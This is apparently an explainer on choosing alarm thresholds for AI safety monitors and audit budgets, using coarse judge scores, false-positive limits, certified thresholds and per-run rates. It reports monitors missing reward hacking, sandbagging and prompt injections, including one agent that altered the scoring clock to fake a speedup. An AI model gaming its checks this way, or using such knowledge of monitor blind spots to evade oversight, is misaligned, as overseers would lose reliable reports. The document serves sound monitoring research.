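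The developer can reach 1% by flagging everything at 90 or more and a random part of the tie block at 80. The limit leaves room for 60 more false alarms, or 28.6% of the 210 harmless outputs in the block. A random draw flags the same share of the block's 40 harmful outputs on average, or 11.4, which brings expected recall to 41.4%.

| Rule | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 90 or more | 0.4% | 30% |
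| Also flag a random 28.6% of the 80s | 1.0% | 41.4% |
| Flag 80 or more | 2.5% | 70% |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The two cutoffs are points on it, and random flagging reaches every point on the straight segment between them. If $u$ is the share of the tie block that the monitor flags, then in percent

$\text{false positive rate} = 0.4 + 2.1\,u, \qquad \text{recall} = 30 + 40\,u$

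Along this segment, each extra percentage point of false positives gains about 19 points of recall. AUROC is the area under the curve, and counting each tie as one half gives the same area as drawing these straight segments. AUROC therefore describes a monitor that can flag part of a tie block, even if the monitor in use can't.

Random flagging treats outputs with the same score differently, which is hard to defend if an alarm blocks someone's work. This is easier to accept if the alarm only triggers a review, and the reviewers also learn what share of the outputs with that score is harmful. The program should make the random draw once per output and store it, so that scoring the output again gives the same decision.

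### What a finer score could add

The developer could use expected scores, rather than a random draw, to choose which of the 80s to flag, starting from the highest and stopping once 60 more harmless outputs had been included. If 26 of the 40 harmful outputs came before that point, recall would be 56%, compared with 41.4% under random flagging. If all 40 came before any harmless one, recall would reach 70% at a false positive rate of 0.4%. If the harmful outputs all came last, recall would stay at 30%, which is worse than random flagging.

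On the ROC curve, the finer score replaces the straight segment with a path between the same two endpoints. The path bends upwards if the expected score contains information about harm. (This assumes that the score only reorders outputs within the block. An expected score can also move an 80 below a 70.)

AUROC hardly changes in this example, even though recall at a 1% false positive rate can change a lot. The block contains 210 × 40 = 8,400 tied pairs, out of a million pairs of one harmless and one harmful output. Ordering all the tied pairs correctly would raise AUROC by only 0.0042. A developer comparing two readouts should therefore use recall at the intended false positive rate.

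### How many thresholds a score offers

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) measured how often this problem arises. Nine models answered yes/no questions from three datasets and wrote down their confidence. A system would accept answers at or above a confidence threshold and send the rest to people. Across 25 model-dataset pairs, the written confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6. The median share of cases at the most common level was 58%.

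Prompting for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tested. Adding random noise also creates new score levels, but it left the share of answers that the system could accept at a fixed error rate unchanged in 17 of 18 combinations.

A learned combination of ten sub-questions raised the median number of levels to 228 and cut the largest tie to 3% of cases, which allowed finer control over the threshold. However, it required ten calls per item and ranked cases better than the single written confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations.

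Sun and colleagues had token probabilities for two of the nine models. Between 65% and 94% of the resulting confidence values were above 0.99, and rounding to four decimals left 24 to 91 distinct values. They then tried thresholds from a fixed, evenly spaced list. With GPT-4o-mini, the system could accept at most 5% of cases while keeping the error rate among accepted cases at or below 5%. After temperature scaling spread the values out, it could accept 63% to 75%.

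The scaling did not change the order of the cases, so it would not have helped a system that could set its threshold at any exact value. Storing log-odds or unrounded probabilities is a simpler remedy.

Even unrounded probabilities can tie. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, Gemma 3's probability of "yes" took only 144 distinct values on 1,319 school mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1's took 688 on 1,307. The limited numerical precision of the models' computations is a likely cause.

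### A limit on alarms over harmless runs

The benchmark in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests (a decomposition attack). In others, a tool returns text with a hidden instruction that the agent follows (a prompt injection). A monitor scores the messages from 1 to 10 and flags the run if any score reaches the threshold. It may flag at most 10% of harmless runs (the false positive budget).

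Because this limit applies only to harmless runs, a developer can set the threshold without knowing how common misuse is. The share of alarms that are correct does depend on that. In the invented population, the 1% rule flags 100 harmless and about 41 harmful outputs, so 29% of alarms are correct. With only 10 harmful outputs among the 10,000 harmless ones, it would flag about 4 of them, and 4% of alarms would be correct. (Pramod and colleagues call their limit an audit budget, but it differs from reviewing a fixed number of items, because the number of alarms varies with the traffic.)

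Some monitors had no usable threshold within the false positive budget. If a share $\phi$ of harmless runs receives the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything flags at least that share of them. On decomposition attacks, a Gemma 4 monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation caught 95.6% of harmful runs within the budget. On prompt injections, the same monitor's lowest possible false positive rate was 63%.

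Flagging a random 16% of the top-scoring runs would bring that monitor within the budget, with false positives at 10%, but it would catch at most 16% of the harmful runs. The monitor's AUROC was only 0.52, so the main problem was what it was asked to judge. When the prompt asked the same model to judge the agent's latest action instead, AUROC rose to 0.985 and recall within the budget rose to 99.7%.

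Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings per message for the prompted judges they ran themselves. Their main prompts asked for whole numbers, so the averages move in steps of 0.2 and can take 46 values instead of 10. Commercial judges gave only one rating per message. For Llama Guard 4, they used the normalised probability of "unsafe" as the score, converted to the same scale.

Whether a monitor stays within its false-alarm budget also depends on which harmless runs are used to set the threshold. Pramod and colleagues built runs in which the agent refuses a harmful request before acting on it. Monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these runs on most models, at thresholds meant to flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless runs. A service that receives many such requests would exceed its budget unless it included refusals when setting the threshold.

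A low threshold can also make an alarm come too early. On decomposition attacks, the monitor that judged the whole conversation raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 16.6% of harmful runs, even at the best threshold within the budget. Most of the mistimed alarms came before the agent had done anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same runs they used for the results. Choosing them on separate runs lowered the share of harmful runs with a well-timed first alarm by about 12 percentage points on average for the Gemma monitors.

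### METR's monitors at a 5% false positive rate

METR, which evaluates AI models, set its limit at a false positive rate of about 5% because its staff could review that many false alarms during an evaluation. It tested monitors on MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks, but reported results only for runs that people had checked. These included 1,014 harmless runs, about 51 of which would cause false alarms at a 5% rate.

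The monitors checked for reward hacking, which here means exploiting a task's scoring or ignoring its constraints, and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. At the 5% rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking (AUROC 0.96) and 78% of the sandbagging (AUROC 0.91).

The judges rated parts of each transcript from 0 to 10 but rarely used the intermediate scores. GPT-5, the best judge, used them most. With scores this concentrated, the 5% point may fall between two available cutoffs. Achieving a recall figure read from the segment between them would then require flagging at random among cases with the same score. METR also tried using the share of "yes" answers across several yes/no votes as the score. In early tests, this cost much more than one rating and did not perform meaningfully better.

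A better threshold would not have prevented some failures. One agent, which had to make a program run faster, changed the clock that the scoring script used. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a 0, the lowest score, and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A threshold low enough to catch this run would have flagged every run.

MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, so the 87% recall is a rough estimate. Most of its sandbagging examples came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet under instructions to underperform, and METR considers many of them obvious. Recall on subtler sandbagging could be much lower than 78%.

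### Certifying a threshold from harmless cases

The false positive rate at each threshold is known exactly in the invented population, but a real developer has to estimate it from a sample of harmless cases, called a calibration sample. If 5 of 100 sampled cases score above a threshold, the true rate could well be 8%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses an established statistical rule to find thresholds whose true false positive rate stays within a limit with 95% confidence.

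The simplest version puts the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless cases and raises an alarm only for higher scores. If more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above that threshold, then every one of the $m$ cases must have missed the top 5%. The chance of this is at most $0.95^m$. For a limit $\alpha$ and an accepted chance of failure $\delta$, the developer needs

$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$

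With 95% confidence, the minimum numbers are:

| False positive limit | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With these numbers, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, where recall may be very low. A larger sample permits a lower threshold. If the threshold is the $r$-th highest of the $m$ scores and no scores tie, the share of all harmless cases that score above it follows a Beta$(r, m-r+1)$ distribution. The rule is to use the largest $r$ for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the limit.

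Under this rule, a threshold set from 100 harmless cases can be as low as the second-highest score for a 5% limit, or the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. Only one of the 100 cases can therefore score above a threshold certified at 5%. With 372 cases, the threshold for a 5% limit can be as low as the 12th-highest score, which leaves 11 cases (3%) above it. As the sample grows, the developer loses less recall to statistical uncertainty.

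### Why the alarm must exclude the threshold itself

The guarantee covers only cases that score strictly above the threshold, and the calculation excludes those that score exactly at it. This exclusion matters a great deal for a judge that writes round numbers, because its scores can tie with the threshold.

Suppose the 10,000 harmless outputs in the invented population are the calibration sample and the limit is 1%. The rule then picks roughly the 84th-highest score, which is 80. An alarm for scores above 80 flags 40 harmless outputs, or 0.4%. An alarm for scores of 80 or more flags 250, or 2.5%, which exceeds the limit. With the strict inequality, ties make the rule more cautious than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

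Gao's earlier code also raised an alarm when a score equaled the threshold. Correcting this changed no results because no test score exactly equaled a threshold. With a coarse judge, the same mistake could multiply the number of false alarms.

The strict rule can also prevent a coarse monitor from ever raising an alarm. If the sample contains 59 harmless cases and the judge scores one of them 100 out of 100, the threshold for a 5% limit is 100, and no output can score above it.

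A random tie-break avoids some of this loss. The program gives each case, in calibration and in use, a random number that decides the order among equal scores. The scores then effectively never tie, and the guarantee still holds. In the invented population, the 84th-highest case would fall partway through the cases tied at 80. About 0.8% of harmless outputs would rank above it, and recall would be about 38%, compared with 30% under the strict rule alone. An expected score could replace the random number if it orders the tied cases better than chance.

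### From the rate per step to the rate per run

An agent monitor may score every step of a run and stop the run at the first alarm. If each step of a harmless run has a false positive rate $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$1 - (1-p)^n$

If steps were independent, a 5% false alarm rate per step would give a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 5 steps, 40.1% in 10 and 64.2% in 20. Steps in a real run are rarely independent, since an unusual but harmless task may look suspicious throughout. Without independence, the rate for ten steps can be anywhere from 5% (if the same runs cause alarms at every step) to 50% (if no run causes more than one). Gao concludes that the rate per run can't be calculated from the rate per step, however many steps the developer tests.

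The gaps between available thresholds also grow when false alarms are counted per run instead of per step. Suppose the rates from the invented population apply to single steps. Over ten independent steps, a cutoff at 90 would flag 3.9% of harmless runs and a cutoff at 80 would flag 22.4%, although the two differ by only 2.1 percentage points per step. A developer with a limit of 10% would have no cutoff between the two to choose.

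When the program flags at random, it should make one draw for the whole run. If it made a new draw at each step, with a 28.6% chance of flagging, a run that scored 80 ten times would cause an alarm 97% of the time.

The developer can avoid the independence assumption by calibrating on whole runs. The highest score in each harmless run then becomes one calibration case, and the certified threshold limits the share of runs with any false alarm. A 5% limit requires 59 harmless runs. Fifty-nine steps from a few runs would not be enough, because steps in the same run are not independent. It also matters that calibration runs are about as long as real ones, since longer runs have more chances to produce a high score.

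### A high AUROC with no detections

Gao applied certified thresholds to monitors in four settings. The monitors were probes, which read a model's activations, and some versions also used information from the visible text:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False positives and recall, 5% limit | False positives and recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes user input | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
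| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Agent follows an injected instruction, final-token probe | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Same prediction, averaged probe | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| Web agent fails its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first two rows are for monitors that combined activations with text. Gao required at least 80% recall at both limits, and neither monitor met that requirement. The first monitor had only 69 harmless calibration cases, so its 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them, and it flagged far fewer harmless inputs than the limit allowed. Some requests in the refusal test had also appeared in training, but recall at the 5% limit was still 71% on the 762 that had not.

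For the injection test, Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, tried each case ten times. The monitor scored the agent just before its next action, and Gao counted a case as detected if any harmful attempt in it raised an alarm. The probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt.

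Both results are possible because AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates. If every harmful item scored above 92% of the harmless ones but below the other 8%, AUROC would be 0.92, and recall would be zero at any false positive rate below 8%. The test also measured AUROC on single attempts but alarm results on cases of up to ten attempts, which gave the harmless attempts more chances to set a high score.

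The monitor caught none of the 38 harmful cases, but with a sample this small, its true recall could be as high as about 9%. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and labels the result insufficiently supported. The results also changed considerably with the number of attempts per case, so the figure does not predict how the monitor would do if each task ran once.

The 10% setting failed in another way. The final-token probe flagged 14 of 75 cases with a harmless attempt (18.7%), and the version that added text flagged 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more flags would have been 0.17%. The certificate is valid only if the two distributions match, so it could not protect against this difference. The alarms were also spread unevenly across harmless cases. At the 5% setting, a text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of them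 overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

The web-agent test had only 23 harmless calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false positive rate and recall were therefore both zero, and Gao doesn't count this as meeting the limit.

The formulas, including the minimum sample sizes, the strict inequality and the difference between steps and runs, also apply to language model judges because they use only the scores. The recall figures don't apply, since the monitors were trained probes on small models. Ties did not cause the probes' missed cases, because no test score equalled a threshold. A judge with the same weak separation among high scores would also have the problem of coarse scores.

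### When to set the cutoff again

A threshold can keep roughly the same false positive rate on new items from the same source. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) tested detectors of failures in multi-step reasoning. It set their thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on some questions, and the rates on new questions from the same datasets were between 4.5% and 5.1%. The rate can nearly double when the new cases differ from the old ones, as in Gao's injection test.

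Changing the monitor can have the same effect even if the traffic stays the same. Suppose a new prompt makes the judge score every output in the invented population 10 points lower. The order of the outputs and the AUROC don't change. But a cutoff at 80 now flags only the outputs that used to score 90 or more, so recall falls from 70% to 30%. The false positive rate also falls, from 2.5% to 0.4%, so a developer who watches only for too many false alarms would not notice the drop in recall.

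Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) gives real examples of scores changing while their order stays almost the same. Three judges scored 1,094 coding-agent runs for severity from 1 to 10, with different parts of the prompt removed. Removing the rubric that explained each score raised the average error by 0.084 points, about twice what Apollo Research attributes to noise. The rank correlation with the reference scores changed by only 0.003, well within noise. Removing the worked example had a similar but smaller effect.

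The reference scores came from other models using that rubric, so the comparison favours prompts that include it. The average error also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. Even so, a stable rank correlation is not enough to justify keeping an old cutoff. Telling the judges not to write out their reasoning did more damage, raising the error by 0.254 points and lowering the rank correlation by 0.073. Changing the cutoff can't correct the worse ranking.

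Replacing the judge requires a new cutoff too, because judges differ in how severely they score the same runs, as Apollo Research found when it compared 16 models. Switching from the greedy rating to the expected score also requires one, because the two can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, as in the earlier example of an alignment score. At the top of the scale, an output with a greedy rating of 100 has an expected score below 100 unless the judge is certain.

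A developer can convert an old cutoff to a new score only if the new score is a fixed, strictly increasing function of the old one. For example, a cutoff of 0.95 on the normalised probability of "yes" becomes 2.94 in log-odds and flags the same outputs. No such conversion exists from greedy ratings to expected scores, because outputs with the same greedy rating can have different expected scores.

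In all other cases, the developer has to score a sample of recent harmless outputs with the new judge, prompt and readout, and choose the threshold from those scores. The developer needs harmful examples only to measure recall, the share of harmful outputs that the new threshold catches, because the old recall figure no longer applies.

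## Spending a fixed audit budget

Under a false positive limit, the number of alarms varies with the traffic, but a review team often has a fixed capacity, such as 150 outputs a week. The program then sends reviewers the 150 highest-scoring outputs. If several outputs tie at the cutoff, it chooses randomly among them to fill the remaining places.

Only the order of the scores matters here, so a badly calibrated score can still work. For example, a new prompt that lowered every score by 10 points would leave the top 150 unchanged. Calibration does matter when one queue mixes scores from different judges or prompts, because a severe judge's items would displace a lenient judge's.

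### Drawing at random within the tie block

In the invented population of 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful outputs, 70 outputs score 90 or more, and 30 of those are harmful. Another 250 score 80, and 40 of those are harmful. If reviewers can read 150 outputs, they read all 70 at the top, which leaves 80 reviews for the 250 outputs tied at 80.

McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, worked out the expected recall for search results, which can also tie at a cutoff. Let $W$ be the number of harmful items overall and $R$ the number ranked above the tie block. If the block has $n$ items, $r$ of them harmful, and $j$ places are left, then

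$\text{expected recall} = \frac{1}{W}\left(R + j\,\frac{r}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{100}\left(30 + 80 \times \frac{40}{250}\right) = 42.8\%$

This equals the average over every possible order of the tied items. A single draw can catch more or fewer. The number of harmful outputs it picks from the block has a standard deviation of

$\sqrt{j\,\frac{r}{n}\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)\frac{n-j}{n-1}} \approx 2.7$

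so most draws catch between 37 and 48 of the 100 harmful outputs. Two monitors of equal quality could easily differ by several points on one draw each. McSherry and Najork found that the choice among valid orders could change which scoring function came out ahead in their web search tests. They therefore recommend reporting the expected value.

Leaving tied items in their original order is worse than choosing among them at random. If the file lists outputs by time, reviewers would see the earliest 80 tied outputs every week and never the later ones.

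A fixed budget also stays the same when the number of harmful outputs rises. If the number of harmful outputs at every score doubled, 100 outputs would score 90 or more, leaving 50 places for a tie block of 290. The reviewers would catch about 74 of 200 harmful outputs, and recall would fall from 42.8% to 36.9%.

### Re-scoring only the tied items

A second score, such as the expected score, can replace the random draw. The table shows how many harmful outputs the reviewers would then catch on average, assuming that the second scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread:

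| Harmful–harmless pairs in the block ordered correctly | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs reviewed | 42.8 | 47 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 70 |

If a judge returns log-probabilities, the program can compute the expected score from the original call. Otherwise, it has to sample more ratings, but only for outputs where they could change the selection. Sampling ten extra ratings for each of the 250 tied outputs takes 2,500 calls, compared with 101,000 for all 10,100 outputs. At the $0.42 per score that Apollo Research reported for Claude Opus 4.8, the cost is $1,050 instead of about $42,400.

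The alternative is to pay for more reviews. Each additional review in the tie block finds 0.16 harmful outputs on average. If re-scoring orders 70% of the pairs correctly, it helps find about 9.5 more harmful outputs, as many as 59 extra reviews would. In that case, re-scoring is cheaper if a human review costs more than about $18. Scoring each output once with a different model would take only 250 calls and, based on the earlier evidence on averaging different judges, may help more than ten repeats.

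Re-scoring the block can't bring an output that first scored 70 or less into the audit. This matters most if the first score was a single sampled rating, since a harmful output may have received an unusually low one by chance. In that case, the program can also re-score outputs just below the block, though this takes more compute.

### The error rate among unreviewed outputs

People who use unreviewed outputs may care more about how many of those outputs are harmful than about recall. Gulati and Wunder show that, at a given budget, one figure determines the other.

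Suppose that a share $\pi$ of $N$ outputs is harmful, the reviewers read a share $b$ of all outputs, and recall is $R$. The selection misses $\pi N(1-R)$ harmful outputs, and $(1-b)N$ outputs go unreviewed. Dividing the first number by the second gives

$\text{residual error rate} = \pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$

In the example, the random draw leaves 57.2 harmful outputs among 9,950 unreviewed ones, or 0.57%. Perfect ordering of the tie block leaves 30, or 0.30%. Without review, the rate would be 0.99%.

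When a study reports higher recall and lower residual error at the same budget, both figures therefore describe the same improvement. By the same formula, each additional point of recall lowers the residual rate by $\pi/(1-b)$ points, so it is worth more where errors are common.

Both measures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021), a critique of how lawyers search large document collections for evidence, points out that overall recall is the product of the recall at each successive stage. If reviewers recognise 75% of the harmful outputs that reach them, the 42.8 in the example fall to 32.1.

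### Yes-probabilities against an activation probe

Gulati and Wunder measured what two scores catch at a fixed audit budget. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder competition problems), and each model then judged its own solutions. One score was the judge's normalised yes-probability. The other came from a probe that read the judge's activations at the same point in the same prompt.

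The probe was a small neural network trained on activations from 32 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. These were the heads that individually best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data. The score was the average output of five training runs. Each probe needed about 7,000 solutions with known correctness, while the yes-probability needed none.

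Both scores then picked the 5% of test solutions most likely to be wrong:

| Model and dataset | Solutions that were wrong | Recall, yes-probability | Recall, probe | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
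| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

The probe found a larger share of the errors than the yes-probability did in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows why some gains are small. Llama got almost half of the MATH problems wrong, so 5% of the solutions can't include more than about 10% of the errors. The probe gained only 2.1 points there, but nearly every solution it picked was wrong, compared with about 79% of those the yes-probability picked.

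The advantage shrank at larger budgets. At 10% review, the probe was ahead in all six settings, but only four of the differences were statistically clear. At 20%, it had no clear advantage for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K.

Ties had almost no effect, because the groups of solutions with the same yes-probability at the 5% cutoff contained only one or two solutions. The probe's gains therefore came from information in the activations that was missing from the yes-probability. Some of that information may concern the labels rather than the mathematics. The MATH scoring compared answers as text and could mark 0.5 wrong when the reference was ½, so a probe trained on those labels could learn which answer formats are marked wrong.

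Gulati and Wunder's probes transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.27 lower than a probe trained on the test dataset's own training data. The yes-probability beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model and the permitted length of solutions, so the drop can't be attributed to the different problems alone. For a team without labelled examples from its own setting, the yes-probability is the safer choice.

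A score based on seven surface features of the solution, such as its length and the number of arithmetic symbols, needed much less compute and transferred better, losing at most 0.03 of AUROC between datasets. It beat Llama's yes-probability on MATH even when trained on GSM8K (0.771 against 0.696), though the yes-probability was clearly better in four of the six transfer tests. A team can include such a baseline with almost no extra compute.

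A team can also spend the budget on having the model solve the most doubtful problems again, instead of paying reviewers. Gulati and Wunder tried this on GSM8K, taking a majority vote over five new solutions for 10% of the problems. With Llama, choosing the problems by the probe raised accuracy 2.2 points more than choosing them at random, and 1.2 points more than choosing them by the yes-probability. With Gemma, the probe did as well as the yes-probability and 0.9 points better than random choice. A score that finds errors is not ideal for choosing which problems to solve again, because the model may get the same ones wrong. New solutions can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, which happened on 28 problems when Llama solved all 1,308 again.

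### AUROC as an average over budgets

For Qwen on GSM8K, the yes-probability had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), but its recall of errors was 9.3 points lower at 5% review. Gulati and Wunder explain how this can happen by proving that AUROC depends on the average recall over all possible budgets.

Let the budget $m$ grow from none of the items to all of them. If the selection so far contains a share $R$ of the errors and a share $F$ of the correct items, and errors make up a share $\pi$ of all items, then

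$m = \pi R + (1-\pi) F$

Averaging recall over all budgets means integrating $R$ over $m$, which splits into two parts:

$\int_0^1 R\,dm = \pi\int R\,dR + (1-\pi)\int R\,dF = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$

The first integral is one half because $R$ runs from 0 to 1. The second is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). At a given error rate, a higher AUROC therefore means a higher average recall, but this average counts a budget of 80% as much as one of 5%. For Qwen, average recall was 84.3% with the yes-probability and 83.0% with the probe. The yes-probability did worse at small budgets but made up for it at larger ones, which a team that can review only one solution in twenty will never use.

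In the invented population, ordering the tie block perfectly adds only 0.0042 to AUROC but 27.2 percentage points to recall at 150 reviews. The order within the block matters only for budgets between 70 and 320 reviews, out of a possible 10,100.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, warned that AUROC can mislead when two ROC curves cross, as they must for Qwen's two scores. He also argued that AUROC weighs the costs of false positives and false negatives differently for each classifier if users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUROC has a consistent meaning if the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item. Without tied scores, this amounts to choosing the review budget at random. Their defence is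 sound, but a team that knows its budget should compare scores by their recall at that budget.

### What a one-bit verdict would catch

Gulati and Wunder left the judge's yes/no verdict out of their main comparison and reported only its AUROC, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 across the six settings, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the yes-probability. For a score with only two values, AUROC sets an upper limit on recall at 5% review but doesn't determine it.

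Let $T$ be the share of wrong solutions that get a "no" and $F$ the share of correct ones that do. For a yes/no verdict, $T - F = 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1$. At a budget $b$, recall is highest if the "no" verdicts fill the budget exactly, with none left over and no need to draw from the "yes" pile. Solving for $T$ in that case gives

$\text{recall} \le b + (1-\pi)(2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$

For Qwen on GSM8K, where the verdict's AUROC was 0.582, the verdict could have found at most about 20% of the errors at 5% review, while the yes-probability found 30.8%. For Llama on MATH, the verdict's limit is 7.2%, and the yes-probability found 8.0%. The yes-probability must therefore have found more errors than the verdict in these two settings. In the other four, the verdict's limit is higher than the yes-probability's recall, so we can't tell which found more errors.

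No published experiment appears to compare a monitor's expected score with its written score at the same review budget. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes close, since it took token probabilities from a Mistral judge and had a Qwen judge write its probabilities as numbers. But the two kinds of score came from different judges, and the goal was to estimate average human ratings rather than to find bad outputs.

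A team can run the missing test on its own data without extra reviews. For a few rounds, it stores the expected scores but still draws at random within the tie block. Each round in the example would yield about 13 harmful and 67 harmless outputs from that block. The team then compares every harmful output with every harmless one and counts how often the harmful one has the higher expected score. A result of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points after one round and about 4 after five. If the result is clearly above 50%, the team can select outputs within the block by expected score instead of at random.

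### Keeping some reviews random

Reviewing only the highest scores gives a team no information about the rest. In the example, 30 harmful outputs score 70 or less, and no reviewer reads any of them. The team finds about 43 harmful outputs among the 150 it reviews, but can't tell whether the 9,780 lower-scoring outputs contain 30 more or 1,000. The random draw at the cutoff lets the team estimate how many harmful outputs are in the tie block, but not how many score lower.

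The team can learn about the low-scoring outputs by reserving some reviews for a random sample of them. Moving 15 reviews there from the tie block would lower the expected catch from 42.8 to about 40.4. About 95% of the time, those 15 reviews would find no harm. If they found one harmful output, the team would estimate 652 in the whole group (9,780 / 15), far above the true 30. The random reviews become useful only when the team pools them over many rounds.

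Lawyers have the same problem in document review, where "elusion" is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's odd fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack object that such samples give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than the stated 2 points.

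The invented population supports them. A random sample of 2,399 of its 9,950 unreviewed outputs would find about 14 harmful ones, give or take 6. The estimated number of missed outputs would then range from about 31 to 83, so recall would be between 34% and 58%. This sample, 16 times the size of the audit budget, could reveal a major failure of the monitor but couldn't confirm a modest improvement.

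The US tax authority, the IRS, pays for both kinds of audit. It selects some tax returns because they look risky and audits about 15,000 a year at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested ways to combine the two on records of random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and then estimated the average underpayment across all of them:

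| Selection and estimate | Tax found | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment, model's estimate | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Same with a 10% random share, model's estimate | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same selection, estimate from the random share only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Risk-weighted random selection | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random selection | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% |

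The average error over 20 repetitions measures bias, and the standard deviation measures how much single estimates varied. Replacing a tenth of the top-ranked audits with random ones cut the model's bias by more than half, and the loss of tax revenue was within the margin of error. Estimating from only the random audits avoids bias in principle, but there were so few that the estimate was very noisy.

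Risk-weighted selection gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit. Because each return's chance is known, the program can divide each result by that chance and get an unbiased estimate from all the audits. A monitoring team could do the same by giving every output some chance of review. The results would still be noisy if harm is rare. Underpayment was common in the tax data, where more than 40% of randomly audited returns showed an underpayment of at least $200, so those figures don't show how large the random share should be for a monitor.

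If the team only wants to measure how common harm is, the best use of 150 reviews is very different. To estimate average human ratings, Liu and colleagues grouped the outputs by score, sampled each group at random in proportion to its size, and weighted the results accordingly. They found this simple method hard to improve on. Using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced its mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. In the invented population, about 145 of the 150 reviews would go to outputs that score 70 or less, and the team would find one or two harmful outputs instead of 43.

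The reviewers shouldn't know which outputs came from the random sample. Grossman and Cormack warn that if reviewers know or can guess how someone has already classified an item, the resulting estimate can be wrong by any amount. A reviewer who sees a score of 10 may skim the output and miss the harm that the random sample is meant to reveal. The team can avoid this by hiding the scores and shuffling the random items in with the others.
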